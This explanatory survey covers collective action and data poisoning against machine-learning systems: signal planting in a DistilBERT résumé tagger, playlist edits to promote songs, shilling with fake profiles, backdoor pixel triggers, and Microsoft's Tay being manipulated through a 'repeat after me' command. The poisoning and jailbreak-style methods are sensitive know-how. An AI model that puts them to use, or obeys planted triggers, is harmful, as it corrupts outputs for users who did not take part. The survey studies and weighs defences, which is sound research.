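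For models whose error has a single lowest point, a collective needs at most a share *G*₀/(*G** + *G*₀) of the data to move the model to a target, where *G*₀ is the size of the ordinary data's gradient at the target and *G** is the size of the gradient from the members' data. If members can produce a gradient nine times as large as the ordinary one, 10% of the data is enough. They need less if the target is close to the model the company would have chosen anyway.

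Neural networks do not have such a simple error function. Hardt and colleagues show that a collective can still move a network steadily toward the collective's target if members can supply new data at every training step and the gradient from the ordinary data stays small throughout. This setting resembles federated learning, in which a company trains a shared model across users' own devices. It does not describe an ordinary recommender well, because users see only the items it picks and so could not work out which data would cancel the gradient. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) applies the theory to training methods that protect privacy, as discussed in the section "How many participants are needed?"

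### A dash in a résumé

To test signal planting, Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 résumés from a major platform for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on general text, to tag each résumé with up to ten software and IT skills. They used 25,000 résumés for training and the other 4,783 for testing. After five passes through the training data, the model made about 97% of its individual skill decisions correctly.

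The signal was a small dash that did not otherwise appear in the résumés, and members of the simulated collective inserted it after every 20 words. The researchers trained the model more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the collective and the target skill. They then added the dash to every test résumé and counted how often the model tagged the résumé with the target skill and how often it ranked that skill first.

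When members could change both the text and the tag, they controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. That was about 1% of all résumés when the target skill was database administrator, 2% for web developer and 5% for software developer, or roughly 250 to 1,250 résumés. Even then, the text-only strategy did not consistently make the target skill the model's top prediction.

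Several results matched the theory. Training for longer made both strategies more effective, as expected when the model is closer to optimal. Giving random tags to some résumés weakened the competing patterns in the data and made the text-only strategy much more effective. The spacing of the dashes made little difference, because a unique symbol is equally rare however often a person repeats it.

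The theory correctly predicted what makes a collective more effective, but not how many people it needs. If no ordinary résumé contains the dash, ξ is 0, and the bound for an optimal learner guarantees complete success to a collective of any size. In practice, even the stronger strategy took dozens of résumés.

This experiment also defined success generously, since a tag counted whether or not the freelancer had the skill. If many people on a real platform used the dash to get a tag they didn't deserve, clients would stop trusting the tag, even on the résumés of people who had earned it. A platform could also remove an unusual symbol before training.

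### Reasons to join

Once a collective has planted a signal, anyone who learns about it can use it. Hardt and colleagues model this free-rider problem. Joining costs a person *c* and brings a benefit of S(α), while people who don't join get a share γ of that benefit without the cost. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) − *c* > γS(α), or equivalently, S(α) > *c*/(1 − γ).

Suppose the burden of joining is 0.1 on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and outsiders get 80% of the benefit. A self-interested person would then join only once the collective was more than 50% successful. Beyond that point everyone has a reason to join, so the collective can sustain itself, but an organiser may have to pay or persuade the early members. If outsiders get the full benefit, as they might by copying a dash, a self-interested person has no reason to join, however successful the collective is.

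The approach also depends on the platform using a model that learns from its users. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, an overview of this research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, contrasts learned predictors with the matching systems that ride-hailing platforms commonly use to assign workers to jobs. When workers outnumber jobs, they have little or no leverage over a matching system. The institute suggests that they divide into groups or take shifts instead.

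### Promoting a song with one edit

A résumé signal helps only the people who use it, but music fans may want a recommender to suggest an artist to strangers. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tests whether fans can make this happen by adding one new song to each of their playlists.

The researchers used a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest songs for continuing a playlist. They trained their own copy on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, a collection of playlists that US Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017, so the experiment did not involve either company's live service.

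The model represents each song as a list of numbers. It combines the lists for a playlist's songs, taking their order into account, and suggests the songs that most closely match the result. It learns by predicting the later part of users' playlists from the earlier part, so it tends to suggest a song after sequences like those that came before that song in the training data.

The researchers trained the model on 980,000 playlists and kept 10,000 for testing. They treated each playlist as belonging to a different user and randomly chose collectives ranging from 0.001% to 2% of playlists. For each test playlist, they gave the model one to ten songs and checked whether the new song appeared anywhere in its suggestions. They repeated this five times with different random samples.

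Each member could make only one edit to a playlist, a limit Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call the authenticity constraint. Formally, the Levenshtein distance between the old and new playlists must be at most 1, meaning that no more than one insertion, deletion or replacement is needed to turn one into the other. The limit keeps the playlist enjoyable for its owner and distinguishes the method from a shilling attack, which relies on fake profiles (see "The case for keeping adversarial inputs out of training").

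### Where to put the song

The researchers devised two rules for placing the song. Suppose a fan's playlist includes a hit that many other members also have and a folk song that hardly anyone knows.

Under the first rule, InClust, the collective finds the most common song across its playlists, and every member who has that song inserts the new one directly before it. The collective then repeats this with the remaining playlists until it has used them all. The model tends to represent sequences that lead up to the same song similarly, so this rule concentrates the members' effort on one type of playlist at a time. This helps because a song that narrowly misses the list of suggestions gains nothing.

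Under the second rule, DirLoF, the fan puts the new song directly after the folk song, which is the least common song in the playlist. The training data contains few examples of what follows a rare song, so a single insertion may outweigh them. Close to half of the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so fans have many chances to do this.

Where members placed the song mattered a great deal. When they all put it in the same position, such as first or sixth, the model almost never suggested it. Random positions, which required fans to agree only on the song, did not work for the smallest collectives but had some effect for larger ones.

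### What the amplification figures mean

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared the rules using amplification, which is the gain in recommendations relative to the share of playlists edited:

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

S(α) is the share of test playlists for which the model suggests the song. S(0) is zero here because the song was new. An amplification of 1 means that editing 1% of playlists gets the song suggested for 1% of test playlists. Multiplying amplification by α gives the share of test playlists the campaign reached.

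| Share of playlists edited | Number edited | Placement rule | Amplification | Test playlists that got the song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | About 200 | DirLoF | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | DirLoF | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | About 2,000 | DirLoF | 10.7 | 2.1% |
| 2% | About 20,000 | InClust | About 10 | About 20% |

The smallest collective in the table had the highest amplification, but its song appeared for only about one test playlist in 200. The largest had less than half the amplification and reached about one in five. The smallest collective's result would matter to an unknown artist with 200 committed fans, but it would be a very small change for the platform.

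In the paper, a collective with under 0.01% of the training data could get its song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data, but the model hardly ever recommends songs that rare. With 60 edited playlists and an amplification of 25, the collective's song would reach only about 0.15% of test playlists. A typical song that appears in 2% of playlists has an amplification of about 1.8 and so reaches 3.6% of test playlists, while the collective's song would reach 20% at the same frequency.

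To illustrate the potential value, the researchers suggest that an amplification of 25 might turn $40 in royalties from 10,000 streams into $1,000. This assumes that streams would rise by the same factor, but amplification compares suggestions with edited playlists and does not measure how many people would play the song. The test also counted a song at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, although listeners may never reach the bottom.

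Even with these limits, the collectives were far smaller than the 30% of users in the simulated film strikes. The goals were also very different, since getting one song into some lists requires much less influence than making recommendations worse for everybody.

### Finding out which songs are rare

Members can carry out InClust by counting the songs in their own playlists, perhaps with a shared app. DirLoF requires them to know which songs are rare across the whole training dataset, which the company does not normally publish.

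Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested how well the rule worked with incomplete information. A collective with 1% of the playlists achieved about 30% of the amplification possible with complete information when it could see another 1% of the data, and more than half when it could see 10%. It achieved over 85% when it used Spotify's public streaming counts instead, even though the counts were from 2024 and the playlists were made between 2010 and 2017. A collective a tenth of that size achieved about half with the same counts. More recent playlists would probably match the counts better.

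Members did not need to know the model's internal settings. The method still worked when the researchers varied those settings, but it became less effective when they stopped training early, as Hardt and colleagues' theory would predict.

### Effects on listeners and other artists

Every list has a fixed number of places, so adding one song removes another. The researchers measured this displacement for a hybrid of the two rules, in which members used InClust where enough of them shared a popular song and DirLoF elsewhere.

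The recommender's overall quality fell only slightly, and members of the collective got recommendations as good as before. A suggestion counted as relevant if the song appeared in the hidden part of the test playlist. Even when a collective controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's appearances displaced a relevant song.

The losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity. With 1% of playlists edited, the researchers found no sign that any particular artist suffered disproportionately, and no other song's recommendations changed nearly as much as the promoted song's. This result covers only one campaign for one song. If fans of hundreds of artists did the same, they would compete for the same recommendation slots, and small losses could add up.

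The simulated members were also a random sample of playlists, whereas fans of one artist tend to share tastes. A real campaign might therefore do well among listeners who already like similar music but reach fewer people outside that group. A live service may also retrain on newer data and use information that playlist edits don't affect, such as skips or the sound of each track.

### Who else could use the method

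Baumann and Mendler-Dünner wanted to help little-known artists, who get little exposure from current recommenders. In their tests without a campaign, 10% of artists received 80% of the model's recommendations. But they warn that popular artists, who have many more fans to recruit, could use the same method to gain still more exposure.

They also warn that someone who controls many playlists could use the same strategy for private gain. The model learns from playlists, regardless of how many people made them. The 200 edited playlists in the smallest campaign in the table could come from 200 fans or from one marketing firm. The limit of one edit per playlist would not distinguish between them, since both would make the same small change to each playlist.

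## The case for correcting a system from outside

Only people whose data a company uses can join a data strike or plant a signal. Someone who lives on a street that Waze recommends to drivers may not have the app. She then has no data to withhold or account to close, but the traffic still passes her door. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) proposed protective optimization technologies (POTs) for people in her position.

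### Why a provider may leave a harm in place

Research on fairness in machine learning mostly gives companies ways to make their systems treat groups of people equally, which helps only if the companies cooperate. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) explains why they may not cooperate.

A company may not know about the harm its system causes, or may know and struggle to correct it. Waze had no explicit way of hearing from people who suffered from its routes but didn't use the app. The game Pokémon Go placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of gaps in its map data, and its developer, Niantic, had difficulty correcting this.

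A company may also profit from the harm. Overdorf and colleagues argued that Uber matches drivers with riders in a way that keeps wages low. A fairness rule could ensure that all groups of drivers earn similar amounts, but they would all still earn too little. The researchers therefore objected to treating such harms as accidents of poor design. They preferred that companies take responsibility for the harms, under pressure from regulation and taxes if necessary, and proposed POTs for cases where companies don't.

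### Utility, benefit and externality

Kulynych and colleagues describe a system by its settings, θ. The utility, U(θ), is the value the provider gets from those settings, and the social benefit, B(θ), is their value to everyone they affect, including people who don't use the system. The provider can't observe B directly, so even a well-meaning one has to rely on an estimate, B̂(θ).

The model starts with an ideal company that wants to increase both U and B̂. It considers only settings where it could not improve one without reducing the other, and picks the one with the highest B̂. Call this choice θ*, and call the choice it would have made with the true benefit θ°. The externality is the difference between them:

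ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB means the company's choice left people worse off than a better-informed choice would have. Suppose a navigation company can send drivers through a town or keep them on the highway.

| | Through town | Highway only |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | 10 | 6 |
| Benefit to drivers | 10 | 6 |
| Effect on residents | −15 | 0 |

If the company's estimate covers only drivers, the company chooses the town. The true benefit is 10 − 15 = −5, compared with 6 for the highway, so ΔB is −11. For utility functions with a single smooth peak, Kulynych and colleagues found by approximation that the externality grows roughly with the square of the error in the company's estimate.

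Better information would not solve everything. Even if B̂ equals B, so that ΔB is zero, every available choice might still be bad for people. For example, a facial recognition system that works equally well for every skin colour still reduces everyone's privacy. A real company may also simply maximise U.

### Choosing inputs when the provider will respond

People outside the company can't choose its settings. They can change some of its inputs, *x*, and the company will then choose new settings that maximise U for the changed inputs. A POT therefore involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

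- The outsiders choose new inputs *x*′ that keep the cost of the change, C(*x* → *x*′), low and make their own measure of benefit, B_pot(θ′), high.
- The company chooses θ′ to maximise U(*x*′, θ′).

To compare two possible changes, the outsiders have to predict how the company would respond to each. They do not change U itself; the section "Can inputs change what a system optimises?" considers whether inputs can do more.

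Kulynych and colleagues define inputs broadly to include what users do in an app, data from third parties, and the regulations and markets in which the company operates. A mayor can therefore deploy a POT by redesigning a street, and a job applicant can deploy one by using software to adapt a résumé to automated screening. They also count techniques that security researchers had published as attacks, such as simulating traffic on Waze with fake devices. A technique qualifies as a POT because of its purpose, and someone else could use the same technique to do harm.

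Some of the ideas came from tactics that people were already improvising. Overdorf and colleagues mention Uber drivers who switched off their apps together to raise fares and residents who reported road closures to Waze. Later sections examine whether such tactics worked.

### Slower streets in Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is next to a bridge into New York City. As Waze grew more popular, drivers avoiding the highway crowded the town's streets at rush hour. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but this turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues worked out how the town could make the shortcut less attractive instead.

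They represented the town as a network of junctions and road segments, each with a travel time. They did not know Waze's routing method, so they assumed that it sends drivers through town whenever a route there is faster than the highway. A planner can add time to chosen segments with speed bumps, stop signs, traffic lights or lower speed limits. B_pot is 1 if no route through town is faster than the highway, and 0 otherwise. The cost is the total length of the segments the planner slows, since changing a longer road probably affects the town more. The planner's problem is to:

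minimise Σ *c*(*s*) · μ(*s*), subject to *t*(*e*) ≥ *t** for every route *e* through town

Here *c*(*s*) is the length of segment *s*, μ(*s*) is 1 if the planner slows that segment and 0 if not, *t*(*e*) is the time the route takes after the changes, and *t** is the time by highway.

Suppose drivers enter a town on Station Road, which is 400 metres long and takes 1 minute. They then take either High Street (1,200 metres, 3 minutes) or Mill Lane (1,500 metres, 3.5 minutes). The highway takes 5 minutes, and the planner can increase the time on any street by 50%. Slowing only High Street would send drivers along Mill Lane, which gets them through town in 4.5 minutes. Slowing both High Street and Mill Lane would work but would affect 2,700 metres of road. The solution that affects the least road is to slow Station Road and High Street, a total of 1,600 metres. The High Street route then takes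 6 minutes and the Mill Lane route takes 5, so neither is faster than the highway.

A real town has too many routes to check individually. Instead, the method assigns each junction a number representing the shortest time from the town's entrance. Along any segment, this number can't rise by more than the segment's travel time. If the exit's number is at least *t** higher than the entrance's, no route can take less than *t**. The problem then needs only one condition per segment, and an open-source solver can handle it.

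The map of Leonia had 251 junctions and 661 segments. With no changes, driving through town took about 4 minutes, so through traffic began when the highway slowed to 31 mph. If the town could increase travel times on its streets by up to 25%, it could keep through traffic away until the highway slowed to 26 mph. With increases of up to 75%, the threshold was 19 mph. On a residential street where people normally drive at 25 mph, the maximum increases would lower speeds to 20 mph and about 14 mph.

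Lieusaint, a larger town in France, had 645 junctions and 1,248 segments, and the route through it took 7 minutes. Through traffic began there when the highway slowed to 16 mph. With the town's streets up to 75% slower, through traffic began only when the highway slowed to below 10 mph.

This protection makes residents' own journeys longer. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the average travel time between all pairs of points in each town, before and after the changes. The increase was larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia, and larger when the plan had to keep drivers out at lower highway speeds.

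This POT changes the roads themselves, without sending Waze false data. Phones move more slowly over new speed bumps, so Waze's measurements remain accurate. A lower speed limit that drivers ignored might have little effect on a map that relies on measured speeds.

However, the plan cannot work if traffic on the highway stops completely, because the route through town is then faster whatever the planner does. The model also keeps travel times in town fixed, although in reality they would rise as more cars arrived. Above all, the plan requires authority over the streets. A town government has that authority, but a group of residents would have to persuade it to act.

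### Loans taken out to be repaid

The other case in *POTs* is a bank that uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The model harms people with little money in their accounts by rejecting those who would have repaid. A collective takes out carefully chosen loans and repays them so that the model makes fewer of these mistakes after retraining.

Formally, the collective picks at most *n* loans to minimise:

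J = Σ L(*x*, *y*; θ′) + λR(θ′)

The sum covers the target group. L is the model's error on an applicant with features *x* and repayment outcome *y*, and θ′ is the model after the bank retrains it with the added loans. R is meant to limit the effect on other applicants, and λ sets its weight. Each added loan must be one the bank's current model would approve.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 German loan records, 70% of them for repaid loans. They trained a simple model on 800 records and tested it on the rest. Its predictions were correct 75.5% of the time, not much better than the roughly 70% it could get by assuming everyone repays. To create possible loans for the collective, they took repaid loans from people outside the target group and varied the details an applicant could change. They retrained the model with each possible loan added separately, ranked the loans by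 J, and chose the best.

Ten added loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, prevented nine wrongful refusals in the target group. Other people may also borrow before the bank retrains, so the researchers repeated the test with 10 or 50 unrelated loans added. The ten chosen loans then prevented seven wrongful refusals. On average, they did not change the number of wrongful refusals among everyone else.

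But the bank also approved more loans to people who would not repay. These approvals rose sharply with the seventh added loan, when the new data began to change how the model treated a loan's purpose. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts harm to the bank, which might respond in ways that hurt poorer applicants later. They suggest adjusting λ to limit the side effects.

The loans and repayments would be genuine, but they could still mislead the model. The borrowers need enough money to repay, while their applications have to resemble those of the target group. The bank would see applicants who look poor repaying their loans, but some of them would not be poor. That might explain part of the rise in bad loans.

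Organising such a group would be difficult because it needs members from varied backgrounds who can afford to borrow, as well as the bank's training data or similar data. The researchers consider the data requirement reasonable because poisoning often works even when the attacker's data and model differ from the real ones, especially if the model is simple. They are less confident that easier credit is a benefit. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so the people who get loans because of this POT could pay the highest prices and eventually lose what they own.

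### Antidote data for recommenders

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) adapted a data poisoning method to make recommendations fairer or less polarised. They left existing ratings unchanged and added new users with carefully chosen ratings, which they called antidote data.

Their recommender resembled the one in the simulated film strikes. The new users' ratings altered the numbers it learned for each film, which changed the predictions for existing users. To choose the ratings, the researchers retrained the recommender with a first attempt at them, calculated how a small change to each new rating would affect their goal, adjusted the ratings, and repeated these steps.

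Polarisation here means how much predictions for the same film differ between users, measured as the variance of each film's predicted ratings, averaged over all films. In a test with 1,000 MovieLens users and 1,000 films, adding ten users reduced polarisation from 0.55 to 0.29, while the typical error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 stars.

The side effects were larger than that small change suggests. The top recommended film changed for 84% of users. The researchers had also chosen settings that made the recommender unusually polarised. Under different settings, it was slightly more accurate and had a polarisation of only 0.2. A cooperative provider could therefore have achieved more by adjusting its own settings, which outsiders can't do.

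Antidote data did less for fairness. Rastegarpanah and colleagues measured individual unfairness as the variance in prediction error across users. On held-out ratings, the best result came from adding 20 new users for every 1,000 existing ones, which cut this variance from 0.1087 to 0.0800, or about 26%. Adding five made almost no difference. Even the best result is well short of the improvement of around 50% given in the paper's introduction.

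### Minority groups that relabel their own data

Antidote data requires users who don't yet exist. In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) instead asked what members of a disadvantaged group could achieve by changing their own data. They used Hardt and colleagues' erasure strategy, in which members change only their labels. The trait to erase is minority membership, and only minority members take part, because the majority may prefer things as they are.

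Ideally, each member would report the label she would have had as a member of the majority. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers devised three ways to estimate who should switch from a negative label to a positive one:

- **Rank by probability:** train a model only on majority data and choose the members whom it considers most likely to have a positive label.
- **Rank by label:** find the majority people most similar to each member and count how many of them have a positive label.
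- **Rank by distance:** choose the members who are closest to majority people with positive labels.

Suppose a recruitment site labels some applicants as having management skills. If a minority applicant lacks the label but eight of the ten most similar majority applicants have it, the second method would rank her highly.

The researchers measured unfairness mainly by the equalised odds gap, which compares how often the model gives positive predictions to minority and majority people with the same true label. Suppose the model classifies 60% of skilled minority applicants and 80% of skilled majority applicants as skilled, and wrongly does the same for 10% of unskilled minority applicants and 20% of unskilled majority applicants. The difference between the groups is 0.2 for skilled applicants and 0.1 for unskilled applicants, so the gap is the average, 0.15.

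A poster by Ben-Dov and colleagues reports a small constructed example in which changing six labels reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error rate stayed at 0.15. The team also tested its three methods for choosing members on six standard datasets, including records of criminal defendants, census data on income and online comments. Choosing members carefully reduced unfairness with fewer label changes than choosing them at random, though none of the three methods was always best. Changing too many labels made unfairness rise again, this time at the majority's expense.

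Larger collectives did better until they included about 30% of the minority. In these experiments, α is the collective's share of the minority, not of all data, according to the project summary *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*. If the minority supplied a tenth of the data, a collective with 30% of the minority would control 3% of all data. Members also needed to know little about the majority. With data from only ten majority people, the first method could achieve a similar balance of fairness and accuracy, but it sometimes needed more label changes.

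Poor estimates weaken the strategy. If members choose the wrong label with probability ρ, and the company's learner is optimal, the bound for erasing a signal becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − 2(1 − α)τ / ((1 − 2ρ)α)

Here α is again a share of all data. In the earlier example with τ = 0.001, a collective with 2% of the data could guarantee about 90% success. If a quarter of its labels are wrong, the guarantee falls to about 80%. For an imperfect learner, the bound subtracts a further term, which grows as the collective shrinks or its estimates get worse.

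A minority acting alone may be unable to make a model fair. Ben-Dov and colleagues analysed a case in which the majority is far larger and different features predict the label in each group. Even if every minority member reported a positive label, the model would still learn the pattern that predicts the majority's labels. It would classify the majority perfectly and do no better than chance for the minority, which gives an equalised odds gap of 0.5. Methods applied by a company can remove the gap, although in the experiments this greatly increased the error rate. When the researchers allowed only a small increase in error, the collective did about as well as the company could.

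### Who could supply the data

The experiments show how a model responds to changed labels, but in several of these datasets people could not change their labels in real life. A defendant can't choose whether the records show a new offence, and a worker can't report a higher income to the census without lying.

Ben-Dov and colleagues list cases where users have more control. Members of a minority could flag slurs that a social network's moderation model misses. Patients who tend to say they are "fine" could consistently report that they are still in pain, so that a model recommending treatments learns how well those treatments work for them. People who pay rent and bills in cash could report these payments to a lender as repaid loans. Job applicants could describe shop work as sales experience, and listeners could replay local music.

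Some of these changes would make the data more accurate. A patient who stops playing down her pain and a user who flags real abuse both give the model better information. Calling rent a repaid loan is more debatable, and playing a song repeatedly to promote it gives a recommender little information about the listener's taste. Ben-Dov and colleagues acknowledge that members may have to act against their own preferences, and that malicious groups could use the same methods.

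Antidote data is the hardest kind to obtain from real people. Rastegarpanah and colleagues suggested that a third party who cannot alter the company's software or existing data could supply it. But their main method requires detailed knowledge of the recommender, and even the simplest version needs the numbers the recommender has learned for each user and film. The ratings that improved fairness were mostly the highest or lowest possible, in nearly the same pattern for every new user, so volunteers would have to submit opinions they did not hold. A company could easily add such data, but from anyone else it would look much like a shilling attack, which the next section discusses.

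### Harm passed on to someone else

Kulynych and colleagues accept that a POT can move harm instead of removing it. Drivers who avoid Leonia, for example, will probably pass through another town. The researchers argue that moving a harm can be worthwhile if it does less damage elsewhere or becomes easier to deal with.

The Leonia plan can't show whether that is true, because it measures benefit only for Leonia. In the earlier example, keeping traffic out of town spares its residents 15 units of harm. If the same cars then go through a similar village, the village's residents suffer 15 units of harm and drivers have a slower journey, so B_pot rises but B falls. People who design a POT know their own situation better than the company does, but they may have no more reason than the company to count harm to others.

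Kulynych and colleagues see a deeper problem in expressing benefit as a single number. Such calculations can hide who gains and who loses, and they leave out power and politics. The researchers even found it hard to justify protective optimization technologies (POTs) in these terms, since a POT may reduce the provider's utility. They instead defend POTs as a way to give some control to people who otherwise have none.

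Companies may also complain that POTs game the system. Kulynych and colleagues reply that they intend POTs for the people least able to cope with a system's effects, and that a POT can draw attention to an injustice as well as reduce it. Their reply supports judging each case by who acts and why, but a company usually sees only the altered data.

### When the provider responds

A company may react by changing its system or filtering out the new inputs. Kulynych and colleagues argue that such a reaction would expose the company's determination to keep its power. But exposure helps only if regulators, customers or journalists pressure the company, and a company that quietly removes suspicious data may expose nothing.

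Kulynych and colleagues also worry about an arms race. If many groups deploy POTs against the same system, those with the most knowledge and money will probably win, and they are unlikely to be the people who most need protection. Systems that track people through many channels are also harder to influence, because changing one input leaves the others intact. The researchers call for tools designed for less powerful groups, but do not explain how to keep more powerful groups from using them.

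A company can also avoid altered training data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the company can train on data from before the campaign began, or wait for a model that the changes no longer affect. The paper therefore proposes a method that works on a finished model. Members of the collective pool what they learn from using an image classifier to build an approximate copy of it. They use the copy to find small changes to their pictures that help the real classifier recognise them correctly, and apply these changes before uploading.

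On standard image collections, modestly sized groups closed most of the accuracy gap for the categories that the classifier recognised worst. People working alone needed up to 308 times as many total requests to the classifier to reach similar accuracy, and groups of as few as five to ten members could save effort by cooperating. The approach does not depend on retraining, but members have to keep altering their pictures for as long as they want the benefit. The company could also restrict the access that members need to build their copy of the classifier.

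## The case for keeping adversarial inputs out of training

A recommender learns from plays, clicks and ratings, which don't show why someone produced them. Fans who add a neglected singer to their playlists produce the same kind of data as a seller who pays for fake customers. Security researchers therefore want companies to look for manipulated inputs and remove them before training, whoever sent them. A company can't check every contributor's motives, and if it guesses wrong, other users get bad recommendations.

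The theory of collective action supports part of this argument, because the bound that Hardt and colleagues derived does not depend on the group's purpose. Research on collective action and research on attacks also measure success in nearly the same way. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner counted how often a recommender suggested the fans' song for playlists outside the campaign. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) counts how often a promoted item appears in the top recommendations of users who had no part in the attack.

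Methods for making a system fairer can also make it less fair. Rastegarpanah and colleagues added invented users to a recommender to reduce unfairness. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) adds fake profiles to increase unfairness, and on data from the music site Last.fm the attack worked best with only 20 of them. Later sections cover similar concerns about fake vehicles on Waze, poisoned documents in a language model's training data, and dishonest ratings of a chatbot's answers.

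### From a few inputs to lasting damage

Hostile data does the most damage when it contains a pattern that honest data never contradicts. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took a standard set of 50,000 training pictures, turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 of them, and gave all 500 the same wrong label. No unaltered picture had the white patch, so the model could learn that the patch meant that label. In a similar test with 1,000 altered pictures, reported in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) found that the trained model gave the false label to 99% of the altered pictures.

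Goel and colleagues also tried a cruder manipulation, labelling half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats. The correctly labelled half contradicted the change. The researchers had to alter 10% of the training data instead of 1% to see a clear effect.

In a recommender, the damage from fake accounts can spread through ordinary customers. Suppose 500 fake accounts get a kettle recommended to 20,000 shoppers, and 2% of them click on it. The next training set will contain 400 clicks from real people as well as the 500 fake profiles. If the company later deletes every fake account, the 400 clicks will remain, even though most of them would not have happened without the attack.

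Existing recommenders behave in ways that could keep such a loop going. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's tests without a campaign, songs that were common in the training data got more than their share of recommendations, while many rare songs got none. An item that fake profiles had made common could therefore keep some of its new exposure. Yandex's music recommender learns partly from tracks that its earlier system served together, so one model's mistakes can also reach the next that way.

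The loop can also correct itself. If the kettle is bad, buyers will give it low ratings, and if a promoted song is dull, listeners will skip it. The risk is greatest for things that attract clicks before people can judge them, such as a video with a misleading title. How often these loops last is an open question. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained each recommender once and then counted its suggestions, so they could not observe the effects of many rounds of retraining. The shilling experiments described below generally have the same limitation.

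As with a data strike, deleting adversarial data does not undo its effects on a model already trained on it. To remove an attacker's influence, a company has to retrain the model or alter its weights directly.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a learning system, but the public evidence does not show that they did so through its training. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot. Within 24 hours, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and the chatbot began to post offensive words and images. Microsoft took it offline and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

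Microsoft's post does not explain the vulnerability or say that the company retrained Tay on users' tweets. It does say that Microsoft expected the chatbot to improve through contact with more people. Tay's website similarly promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Some journalists used this to explain what had gone wrong. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*, for example, stated as fact that Tay had learned racist remarks from other users.

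The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, a student newspaper, offered a simpler explanation in *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016): users could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. The newspaper credited the discovery to Microsoft, although the company's post does not mention it. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed users who had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which is consistent with this explanation. But eWeek also reported that Tay went from parroting users to producing offensive tweets of its own.

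Each possible explanation of Tay's behaviour calls for a different defence. If Tay only repeated text on request, it did not need to learn anything, so filtering its training data would have changed nothing. Microsoft would have had to remove the repeat command or check the replies. If Tay drew on earlier messages in a conversation, the effect might have ended when the conversation did. This was a case of poisoned training only if Microsoft updated the model from users' tweets.

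Tay does show that a coordinated minority can find a weakness that the company's tests missed, and that everyone else may see the results within a day. Experiments with recommenders provide better evidence about training.

### How many fake profiles it takes

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier attacks typically needed fake profiles amounting to more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Many people therefore doubted that the threat was realistic. The paper tests an attack that uses far fewer fake profiles.

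The researchers used public data on book and craft purchases from Amazon, games from Steam, and films from MovieLens. The simulated attacker could see the data of half the users in each dataset, and the number of fake profiles was 0.05% or 0.1% of that half. They then measured how many people in a target group got the promoted item in their top 20 recommendations. The table shows results for one recommender, which works much like the one in the simulated film strikes.

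| Dataset | Fake profiles | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Steam | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| Steam | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |
| MovieLens 1M | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

Ten fake profiles could thus get a book in front of roughly one target user in 90, while an older attack achieved nothing. The smallest results are less certain. All the percentages for books in this comparison are multiples of about 0.095%, or one person in a group of 1,050, so 0.38% may represent only four people. The gain from the single fake profile on MovieLens could be chance, because it was less than 0.4 points and the two figures without an attack differ by almost 0.5.

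The target group for books also consisted of people with similar tastes, and promoting an item to a group that might like it anyway is much easier than promoting it to everyone. When Mao and colleagues instead targeted a random third of all users, ten fake profiles reached 0.40% of them, and five reached about one in 8,500.

These experiments assume a fairly well-informed attacker. In Mao and colleagues' work, the attacker does not know which algorithm the company uses but has data from the same platform, which is plausible if the company has published some of its data. The experiments leave out the cost of opening accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and systems for detecting bots and fraud. Mao and colleagues warn against treating the results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

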